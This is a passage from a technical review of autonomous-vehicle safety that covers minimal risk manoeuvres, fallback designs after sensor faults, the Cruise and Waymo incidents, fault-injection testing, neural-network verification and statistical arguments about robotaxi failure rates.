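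Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the "minimal risk condition" defined in J3016 does not have to be the lowest-risk option available, and that J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard. For example, a car parked across the entrance to a fire station is stable and stopped, so it could meet the definition while blocking fire engines.

UN Regulation 157 is more specific, but it covers only level 3 lane-keeping systems, where a driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the version in force since January 2023. It raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane-change and minimal risk manoeuvre provisions, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises. The main requirements for the manoeuvre are:

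- If the driver ignores a request to take over, the manoeuvre starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may start at once.
- The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming for no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may change lanes only if that reduces the risk.
- The manoeuvre ends at a standstill unless the driver takes over first. The driver can then reactivate the system only after restarting the car.

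At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. Even with a driver as the official backup, the car may have to drive itself for half a kilometre after it issues a takeover request.

Changing lanes to reach the shoulder also requires the car to detect traffic far behind it. If the car has slowed to 100 km/h and another approaches at 200 km/h, a rear sensor with a range of 100 metres gives 3.6 seconds of warning, which is less time than a typical lane change takes. A supplement described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

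### The choices after a fault

Cruise (2024), General Motors' former robotaxi company, ranked faults by how much they impaired the car's ability to drive. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable one, it completed the trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. A more serious fault made it pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it out of places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane. A severe fault therefore limits the car's ability to reach a good stopping place when it most needs one.

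| Response | Sensing | Computing | Brakes and steering | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at lower speed | All round, with enough forward range for the new speed | Full driving software | Both, with a working spare | Normal supply, plus a reserve for stopping |
| Leave the motorway | All round, plus signs and traffic lights | Full driving software and navigation | Both, with a working spare | Several minutes |
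| Pull over | Ahead, behind and towards the shoulder | Enough to plan lane changes | Both | About half a minute |
| Stop in lane | Ahead, or a stored path | A small controller | Brakes, and steering to follow the lane | About ten seconds, then hazard lights |

The half-minute estimate for pulling over assumes a car travelling in the middle lane at 30 metres per second. Two sideways moves of 5 seconds each, followed by gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, take 25 seconds and cover 525 metres.

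In an ordinary car, the driver's strength is the backup for the brakes and steering. If power assistance fails, pushing hard on the pedal still slows the car. A driverless car needs backup hardware instead, such as another brake unit with its own pump, or a steering motor with two sets of windings and separate electronics. Both need independent power supplies, with a switch that isolates a short circuit before it drains the healthy side. Törngren and colleagues assume that engineers can make most of this equipment fault-tolerant, with a flat tyre as an exception.

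A stopped car still uses power for its lights, computers and link to the operator. In July 2026, Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). A driverless truck on the shoulder also has nobody to set out warning triangles. US regulators now let such trucks use warning beacons on the cab (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026).

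### Losing the front lidar at motorway speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its front lidar fails. Its cameras, radar and rear sensors still work, and its policy was trained with sensor dropout. Suppose also that tests have shown that the camera and radar together can detect a stopped vehicle up to 150 metres ahead in clear daylight, 70 metres on a dry night and 40 metres in heavy rain at night. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier fog example, these distances determine the highest safe speed in each condition.

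| Conditions | Highest safe speed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 108 km/h (no reduction) | Move to the slow lane and leave at the next exit |
| Dry night | 85 km/h | Slow down; leave at the next exit if it is close, otherwise pull over |
| Heavy rain at night | 60 km/h | Pull over, because 60 km/h is dangerously slow among fast traffic |
| Heavy rain at night, in a tunnel with no shoulder | 60 km/h | Turn on the hazard lights and pull over after the tunnel |
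| Front radar fails too, at night | Unknown | Stop on the shoulder if the car is beside it, otherwise in lane |
| Main computer fails too | None | Backup controller follows a stored stopping path |

On the dry night, an exit 5 kilometres away takes about three and a half minutes to reach at 85 km/h. If another disabling fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the chance of one during that drive is about 6 in a million. Stopping in the lane would be safer only if it caused a crash less than once in 170,000 stops, which is hard to believe. Drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research cited in the Cruise investigation. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who responds in 2.5 seconds needs about 150 metres to stop behind the stopped car.

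This calculation assumes that the second fault is independent of the first. If water in a connector disabled the lidar, the radar may fail next, and the car should stop sooner. The table therefore needs a column for the cause of the first fault, for use when the car can identify it.

### When the backup takes over from a learned policy

The takeover state is the situation when the backup takes control from the policy, including the car's speed, position and steering angle, and the traffic around it. The backup has to start from whatever state the policy left. If the policy was partway through a lane change, even the instruction "stop in lane" is ambiguous, because the car is partly in both lanes.

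Sometimes the policy can carry out the stop itself. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the main system does this whenever it can detect its own fault, and the backup takes over only when it cannot. A learned policy would need practice at such stops, which ordinary training may never provide. Recordings of human drivers contain few stops on the shoulder, and a reward that penalises leaving the lane teaches the policy to avoid the shoulder. Engineers could change the navigation instruction to "stop on the right", but a policy that has never received it with a sensor missing may respond badly.

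Switching rapidly between the policy and the backup is also dangerous. If the backup steers towards the shoulder and the policy steers back to the lane, the car will weave when control alternates every half second, and drivers behind cannot tell what it is going to do. Even if two controllers are each stable, switching between them at the wrong moments can make the vehicle unstable. For an emergency stop, the simplest remedy is to make the switch one-way, so that the backup keeps control until the car is stationary. Törngren and colleagues leave returning control to the policy as a possible extension to their design.

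A stored stopping path avoids having to plan during the emergency. The car can renew it several times a second:

1. The policy proposes the next short stretch of driving and a stopping path that begins where the stretch ends.
2. The checker tests both.
3. If both pass, the car drives the stretch, and a small separate computer stores the new stopping path.
4. If either fails, or nothing arrives in time, the small computer follows the stopping path it already holds.

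A car that starts with a valid stopping path will then always have one, provided that the checker's predictions about other traffic hold. Following the path without outside sensing is less certain. If the car's estimate of its heading is wrong by half a degree, it drifts about 1 metre over 112 metres of braking, but a car 2 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has only 0.8 metres on each side. Braking at 7 metres per second squared cuts the distance to 64 metres and the drift to 0.6 metres, so the car should brake firmly when it stops without outside sensing. A simple radar brake can respond if another vehicle moves into the path.

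This approach needs little extra hardware. Similarly, *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving*, by vom Dorff, Böddeker and colleagues, proposes a lightweight, verifiable safety design for path planning that avoids excessive redundancy.

If the backup is a learned policy, developers can train it on the situations in which it would have to take over. They run the main policy in simulation, inject a fault at a random moment and save the whole scene. The backup then starts each training run from one of these scenes and is rewarded for reaching a good stopping place without a collision. Developers should include extra scenes from merges and overtaking, where a takeover is hardest. They also have to collect new scenes whenever they update the main policy, because changes in how it drives also change the situations in which the backup takes over.

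The backup also needs an up-to-date picture of the road when it takes over. Törngren and colleagues have it continuously analyze the situation and plan a stop, and they recommend giving it some sensors of its own. In one version of their design, the backup also sends the main system a regular signal that it is working. If the backup fails, the car has to stop even though the main system is still driving well, because the car would have no backup if the main system then failed.

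### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and Cruise published a partly redacted version of their reports. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, but the facts in them are still damaging.

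A human-driven Nissan hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after impact. Just before the collision, she was so close to the car that only her raised leg was in view of its lidars. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it set off again after less than a tenth of a second. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its wheels were turning unevenly, which put the car into a degraded state and made it stop. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

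Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the impact. If the car had recognised either the frontal impact or which lane it was in, it would probably have stayed where it was.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including any underneath it, and wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designing the car to move so soon.

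California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

A programmed rule started this pull-over, but an end-to-end policy could make the same mistake because of a gap in its training. Under the CaRL reward, a collision ends the drive, so the policy is never trained on the seconds that follow. Developers could simulate those seconds, but it is difficult to model a person trapped under a car accurately enough for training. A separate rule that holds the brakes after any impact until a human has checked the scene is easier to verify, though it will sometimes leave a car blocking the road after a minor bump.

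### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance staff help when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed. At Waymo, they answer the car's queries and can resolve situations that the software cannot. According to NHTSA's June 2026 recall report, Waymo expanded remote assistance for cars that enter freeway construction zones.

Remote staff cannot replace an onboard fallback. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres in the 5 seconds that Cruise's staff took to connect. Remote staff also depend on a working network and on what the cameras show. They are most useful once the car has stopped, as long as there are enough of them.

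On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

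*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In about 96% of these stops, the car drove on without manual retrieval. The rest could still cause serious harm. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew's route to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

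Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City records list three such cases involving the fire department. The city thinks it undercounted incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If all 70 served the 829 cars and each answered one request a minute, they could handle 70 requests a minute. If each car asked for help once an hour, about 14 requests would arrive every minute. If each car asked after every 5 minutes of driving, it would get an answer only about once every 12 minutes and stand still for about 7 of them. These request rates are invented, but they show how a backlog can grow when one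 event affects the whole fleet, even if there are more than enough operators for an ordinary day. The power cut was a common-cause failure for the fleet, even though every car's sensors worked.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But more staff would not solve everything. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have to move particular cars first to clear the street. That is difficult if they treat each car separately.

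Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a company director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck but also a human check that Waymo had added out of caution, and a mistaken instruction could affect every car at once. The change is probably still an improvement, because the record of 7,000 crossings suggests that the cars handle most dark junctions well.

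Since July 2026, California law has also required operators to run a phone line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds. That should prevent another 53-minute call. But San Francisco's fire department says remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after a crew reaches them, so firefighters have to move it themselves.

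## Testing and proving how the policy behaves under faults

A policy that reliably pulls over when its lidar fails on an empty road may behave differently when the lidar fails while it is overtaking a van. Engineers can look for such cases through fault injection, deliberately corrupting or removing inputs during tests. They can also try to prove mathematically that the policy behaves acceptably for every input in a given range. Testing works on any policy but covers only the cases engineers try, whereas a proof covers the whole range but is feasible with current tools only for small networks or narrow ranges.

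### A test procedure

For a policy that drives with a camera and a lidar, a test could go like this:

1. Choose the faults and their severities. The list should include total loss, partial damage such as mud, misalignment and late data. It should also include some faults that the policy never encountered in training.
2. Run the policy in a closed-loop simulator, where its actions move the car and so change what the sensors measure next. Inject one fault per run at first, then combinations.
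3. Vary when the fault starts and how long it lasts.
4. Run the same drives without a fault, to learn how many collisions would have happened anyway.
5. Repeat a sample of the runs on a real vehicle, including the worst ones, at low speed or on a closed track.
6. Record collisions, rule violations and the time from the start of the fault to a safe state. Without the last measure, a car that drives on blind for a minute and happens to meet nobody would score as well as one that stops in ten seconds.

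Testing every combination of eight faults, five severities, ten start times and four durations in 100 traffic scenes takes 160,000 runs. At one minute each, that is about 2,700 hours of driving, which is practical for a computer cluster running simulations but not for a test driver.

The experiments in *AD²* suggest that testing only the strongest version of each fault, left on for the whole drive, would miss failures. Two end-to-end agents drove in the CARLA simulator with disturbed cameras while all their other sensors worked normally. Their driving scores fell by up to 99%, and disturbing the images about twice a second could be enough to cause dangerous driving. For some kinds of disturbance, a mild or occasional version did more harm than a strong, continuous one. All the runs used a single route, so chance may explain part of that pattern.

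### Why replayed recordings miss the policy's own errors

Replaying recorded sensor data takes fewer resources than closed-loop testing. Engineers corrupt the recording, feed it to the policy and measure how much the policy's output changes. But the car's motion is fixed in the recording, so it does not respond to the policy's commands.

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, and a smear on the lens makes the policy turn it half a degree too far left every second. In a replay, each image comes from a car that kept to the middle of its lane, so the test records the same small error each time. On the road the errors add up, and if the policy doesn't correct them, the car is about 0.06 × t² metres off course after t seconds. A car with 0.8 metres to spare on each side leaves its lane in less than four seconds.

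Replay can also make a fault look worse than it is. A policy that steers a little too far left and then a little too far right may have a large average error on the recording and still stay in its lane on the road, where it can use the next image to correct each mistake. Replay also cannot measure how long the car takes to reach a safe state, because the recorded car never brakes for the fault.

### Seventy-two faults on a real car

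*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) provides the best measurement of this gap. It collects 41 ways to corrupt camera images and 31 ways to corrupt lidar data, and tests them on two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat. One was a small end-to-end network that turns camera images into steering commands, trained by imitation on 150 drives, without RL. The other was a modular system that groups lidar points into obstacles and plans a path around them.

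The team first applied every fault to a 128-second recording and measured how the outputs changed. They then replayed recordings on the car's computers to find which faults their software could produce fast enough for live use, which meant within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a lidar scan. Finally, they corrupted the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street lined with parked cars. They began with the highest severity and lowered it after each failure, making 119 drives in all.

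Results on the recording were a poor guide to results on the road:

| Fault | Effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at full severity |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail in the image | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at full severity |
| Random thinning of lidar points | 26% of detections lost | Completed the route at full severity |
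| Noise in the lidar points of other road users | 6% of detections lost | Collision at all three severities |

Across all the camera faults, the steering error on the recording correlated moderately (0.56) with the failure rate on the road. But an engineer who road-tested only the five cases with the largest errors on the recording would have missed all five that failed most often on the road. For the lidar system, the same method would have found two of the worst five.

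The lidar collisions may have happened because the system briefly failed to detect nearby vehicles. During the road tests, some vehicles disappeared from its detections for a moment and then reappeared, and a planner that loses a parked car at the wrong moment may steer into it. The system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames on its successful drives, but an average over frames hides such gaps.

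Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the end-to-end network on images with artificial faults, then tested it on drives with real mud on the windscreen, real raindrops, low sun and a wet road. It completed all 12 drives, while the original network completed one. The artificial faults were often crude, so a fault library does not have to be physically exact to be useful for training.

These results may not generalize. The end-to-end network trained and drove on the same street, though in different seasons, and the road tests recorded only one outcome for each combination of fault and severity. The network only steered, at a fixed speed, so the tests could not show whether a policy would slow down or stop when its camera failed.

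### Injecting false perceptions

Engineers can corrupt the perception software's output instead of the sensor data. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, where five cars with right of way approached from the side. They injected nothing in 8,695 runs. In the other 9,661, they could add one of six false perceptions, with a probability between 1% and 50%, as either a lasting or an intermittent fault.

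A little over 1% of the runs without injection ended in a collision, compared with about 4% of the runs with it. In terms of odds (runs with a collision divided by runs without one), that is an increase by a factor of 3.09. The factor varied with the type of false perception:

| False perception | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 |
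| Objects appear rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Data arrive late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong | 1.46 (could be chance) |

The details of a fault mattered as much as its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating objects 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while the same rotation to the left had no clear effect. Hiding the third crossing car, or putting a phantom in its place, cut the odds by about three quarters. Testing only one version of each fault could easily have produced a different ranking.

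Lasting faults raised the odds by a factor of 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. The figure for lasting faults underestimates the effect of such a fault once it occurs, because a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether the fault would appear, and only about 18% of those runs contained one.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues report that lasting faults reduced the closest distance to another vehicle by an average of 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. If the whole reduction came from 18% of the runs, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the original distance. Something else probably differed between the runs with and without injected faults. The collision figures look more reliable, because faults with a probability of 1% or 5% did not clearly change the odds of a collision.

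The car followed a simple hand-written rule to wait for a gap in traffic, so the factors do not carry over to a learned policy or to other junctions. The method also needs an object list to alter. For a pure end-to-end policy, engineers would have to erase the crossing car from the camera images and the lidar points together, and fill in the background behind it.

### Searching for failures on purpose

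Random tests often miss failures that need several conditions at once. Suppose a policy crashes only if the lidar fails within a particular half-second of a 50-second drive, the sun's height is within a particular 5% of its range, and the van's sideways position is within a particular 2%. One random run in 100,000 meets all three conditions, so 10,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of including the crash.

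Adversarial search uses each result to choose the next test. The software might repeatedly take the runs in which the car came closest to the van, change their conditions slightly and run them again. A run that misses the van by a metre can then lead to one that misses by half a metre, and eventually to a crash. The adversary can also be a policy trained by RL, like the opponents that toppled simulated runners by lying on the ground. The conditions should stay within what sensors and road users could do, because a crash that requires an impossible fault wastes the engineers' time.

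Random testing may be enough when there are few conditions to vary. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) found most of the failures of a simulated emergency-braking system by sampling starting states and viewing conditions uniformly.

An adversarial search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, as the repeated attacks on KataGo illustrated. The search relies on near misses to locate failures, and some failures have none around them. For example, a policy might brake perfectly when lidar data are up to 0.4 seconds late but not at all when they are later, so results below 0.4 seconds would not guide the search towards the failure. A search that rewards closeness to the van may also overlook failures at red lights, and no search can find a fault that the simulator leaves out.

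*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems for verification tools. Its designers planted failing inputs in some of the problems and made them hard to find with a standard search method that follows the network's gradients. A tester who relied on that method could declare such a network safe even though a failing input exists.

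### Proving a bound for every input

Formal verification starts from a range of inputs and calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Consider a policy with a single neuron:

braking = max(0, 2 − 0.1 × distance)

The distance to the obstacle is in metres and the braking in metres per second squared. If the sensor reads between 10 and 14 metres, then 0.1 × distance lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and the braking lies between 0.6 and 1.0. This calculation proves that the car brakes at 0.6 or more for all of the infinitely many readings in that range.

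If the sensor fails, the reading may be anything from 0 to 100 metres. The bound then widens to between 0 and 2, the neuron's full output range, so engineers can prove nothing useful from it. They can narrow the range again by having software replace the lost reading with a fixed value. The choice of value matters because the car always brakes at 2 if the value is 0 metres and never brakes if it is 100 metres. The replacement also works only if something detects the fault.

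A second sensor can rescue the proof, but only if the policy combines the two in the right way. Suppose the camera's distance could be anything from 0 to 100 metres and the lidar's is still between 10 and 14:

| Distance used in the formula | Range that contains it | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two | 0 to 14 metres | 0.6 to 2 |
| The average of the two | 5 to 57 metres | 0 to 1.5 |

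A policy that uses the smaller distance still provably brakes at 0.6 or more, though it may brake harder than necessary, while a policy that uses the average may not brake at all. The two policies have the same sensors and would behave identically while both sensors work. A learned policy might behave like either one, or do something in between that varies with the situation. A proof would establish how it behaves for a whole range of readings at once.

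In a network with many neurons, simple bounds become too wide. Suppose two neurons each compute 0.1 × distance and a third subtracts one from the other, so the true result is always 0. For distances from 10 to 14 metres, a method that treats the two neurons separately gives each a range of 1.0 to 1.4, and their difference a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Verification tools narrow these ranges by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. If the ranges are still too wide, the tools split the problem into cases, such as 10 to 12 metres and 12 to 14, or one case where a neuron is active and another where it outputs zero. The number of cases can double with every neuron split, which is the main reason large networks take so long to verify.

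### Following the bound through time

Reachability analysis checks whether the car stops in time, which a proof about one braking command does not show. It calculates all the states the car could be in after one step, uses them as the starting range for the next step, and repeats this until the car has stopped or might have hit something.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped van at 5 metres per second, starts somewhere between 10 and 14 metres away, and sets its braking once a second with the one-neuron policy. The simplest analysis keeps one range for distance and another for speed:

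| Time | Distances that can really occur | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 to 14 metres | 10 to 14 metres |
| 1 second | 5.5 to 9.3 metres | 5.3 to 9.5 metres |
| 2 seconds | 2.2 to 5.4 metres | 1.4 to 6.2 metres |
| 3 seconds | 0.6 to 2.8 metres | −1.2 to 4.6 metres |

The car always stops at least 0.4 metres short of the van, but the analysis cannot rule out a crash because its ranges include a car that is both as close and as fast as possible. No such car exists, since a car that starts closer also brakes harder. Splitting the starting range into eight half-metre pieces and analysing each separately narrows the ranges enough to prove that the car never hits the van. Splitting four variables into eight pieces each would produce 4,096 cases.

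Splitting does not help when the sensor is lost, because the braking could then really be zero at every step. With no braking, a car that started 10 metres away would travel 15 metres in three seconds. The proof fails in this case because the policy may be unsafe.

Policies that take positions and speeds as input are fairly easy to analyse in this way, but few studies deal with camera images directly, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) identify two obstacles to doing so: no equation predicts a camera's image from the car's position, and bounds propagated through thousands of pixels loosen at every step.

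Researchers usually get around the first obstacle by training a second network to generate an image from the car's position, and analysing that network and the policy together. Geng and colleagues use a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. They address the second obstacle by splitting along whichever variable most changes the policy's actions. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, this cut the share of starting states left undecided from 21.88% to 8.18%.

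One image per state leaves out changes in light and weather, which matter most when studying degraded sensing. The generator built by Akinwande and colleagues therefore also takes a range for each physical condition, such as lighting, and the analysis covers every combination. They tested their verification method on an emergency-braking system, counting a starting state as resolved if the analysis marked it as either safe or unsafe. For a greyscale version with an older image generator, their method resolved all the starting states, while the best previous method had left 38% unresolved. For a colour version with the new generator, which nobody had verified before, it resolved more than 80%.

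Engineers could presumably add fog density or the size of a lens smear as another range. The proof would then cover every fog and smear the generator can produce. It holds for the real car only as far as the generated images match what the car's camera would record, and checking that match still requires testing.

### What current tools can handle

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on gives the clearest picture of the state of the art. It has grown from eight teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. These four benchmarks show the range of sizes:

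| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable turn advice over a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 3,072 | Same label if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same label after small changes to the pixels |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

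Participants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include, so the 94% does not predict results for driving policies. The Passat's driving network is tiny by current standards, yet it takes in 633,600 numbers per image, about four times as many as VGG-16. One benchmark in a secondary track has 1.2 million inputs but only six problems.

The narrow input range is a bigger limitation for work on sensor faults. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness, too small for most people to notice, whereas mud or glare can take a pixel from black to white. One benchmark covers camera shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of about 0.00025 degrees. The misaligned camera in Mobileye's example had turned several thousand times further, which could make a car on the roadside look like one in the lane.

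Proofs quickly become harder to obtain as the ranges widen. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With changes of up to 2/255, one network labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a tool could prove robustness for 66%. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

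The tools can also be wrong. In the main track, an early version of one tool gave 955 incorrect results, a more established tool gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, gave none. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that other software can check, so that engineers don't have to trust the tools.

### Why "never hit a pedestrian" is hard to state over pixels

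A verification tool needs an exact description of the inputs and of the outputs it should rule out. For the aircraft network, an engineer can write "another aircraft is between these distances and approaching at these speeds". For a camera, the equivalent would be "all images in which a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead", but no formula defines that set because pedestrians differ in clothing, posture and size, and may be partly hidden. Software that could decide whether any image belongs to the set would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and engineers who had one would have little need for the proof.

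Pixel benchmarks avoid the problem by starting from one recorded image and allowing small changes to it. In a benchmark with a simplified object detector, for example, a tool has to prove that the network still finds the same object, such as a pedestrian, after any such change. The proof covers only that image and those small changes, so if the pedestrian steps to the left, the new image needs its own proof.

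The output side is also difficult because a driving policy outputs a path, and whether that path leads to a collision depends on what the pedestrian does over the next few seconds. Engineers can define "never hit" in terms of positions and speeds, as reachability analysis does, but they then need assumptions about how people move and a generator that draws people realistically. The proof does not cover a pedestrian unlike any the generator can draw.

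## Showing that the failure rate is low enough

Regulators would most like to know how often the car will hurt someone in ordinary traffic, and neither fault injection nor a proof gives this rate. The direct way to measure it is to drive the car and count injuries and deaths, but for events as rare as deaths this requires driving an enormous distance.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a car fails in any given mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

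(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a car that has driven 3 million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applies the same formula to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

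Measuring the failure rate takes more driving than putting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% would require the fleet to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. More common events require fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher.

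Matching the average driver is also a modest goal. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) note that illegal and careless driving heavily affects the statistics on human driving. They argue that a good average is necessary but not sufficient, since a car could beat the human average and still take risks that no careful driver would.

### What Waymo's record supports

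When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, their successor, has passed 200 million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, even no deaths over 200 million miles would only put the death rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles. That limit is above the US average, so Waymo's mileage is not yet enough to show that its death rate is lower than average.

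Waymo's crash data are strong evidence of a reduction in injury crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Those figures imply about 3 crashes where 58 were expected. Waymo's count may be low by chance, and the true number to expect could be nearly 8, but that would still be a reduction of more than 85%. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 841 crashes, or 82%, which chance can hardly explain.

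The bigger uncertainty is the human benchmark. It has to describe drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities, and people do not report every minor crash to the police. Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, with a wide margin of error because there were so few. A flawed benchmark could shift this percentage a lot, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than five to erase the reduction.

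None of this measures how the cars behave after a sensor fails. Suppose a car loses its front lidar once in 10,000 hours. At an average of 25 mph, 200 million miles takes 8 million hours and would include about 800 such losses. If none led to serious harm, the rule of three would put the risk below 3/800, or about 0.4% per loss. That would be useful evidence, but Waymo's published crash rates do not separate drives with a failed sensor from the rest.

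### Whether the evidence survives a new version

Waymo used more than one version of its software over its 200 million miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* takes the strict view that changing even one line of code creates a new system, so the count of miles has to start again. The paper sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers, and estimates that checking this would take about thirty billion miles for every version.

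A bad version could easily pass a shorter test. Suppose the car causes an average of one death per 100 million hours, ten times the target rate. There is still about a 37% chance that it would cause no deaths in 100 million hours of testing.

The strict view goes too far for small changes to ordinary software. If engineers correct a rule for school buses, they can inspect the change and argue that it doesn't affect motorway driving. They can't argue this after retraining an end-to-end policy, because retraining can adjust every weight in the network. The new version may drive better on average but no longer handle some rare situation. A long record over many versions is therefore mainly evidence that the company catches bad versions before release. That evidence is useful, but a rushed release or a new training method weakens it.

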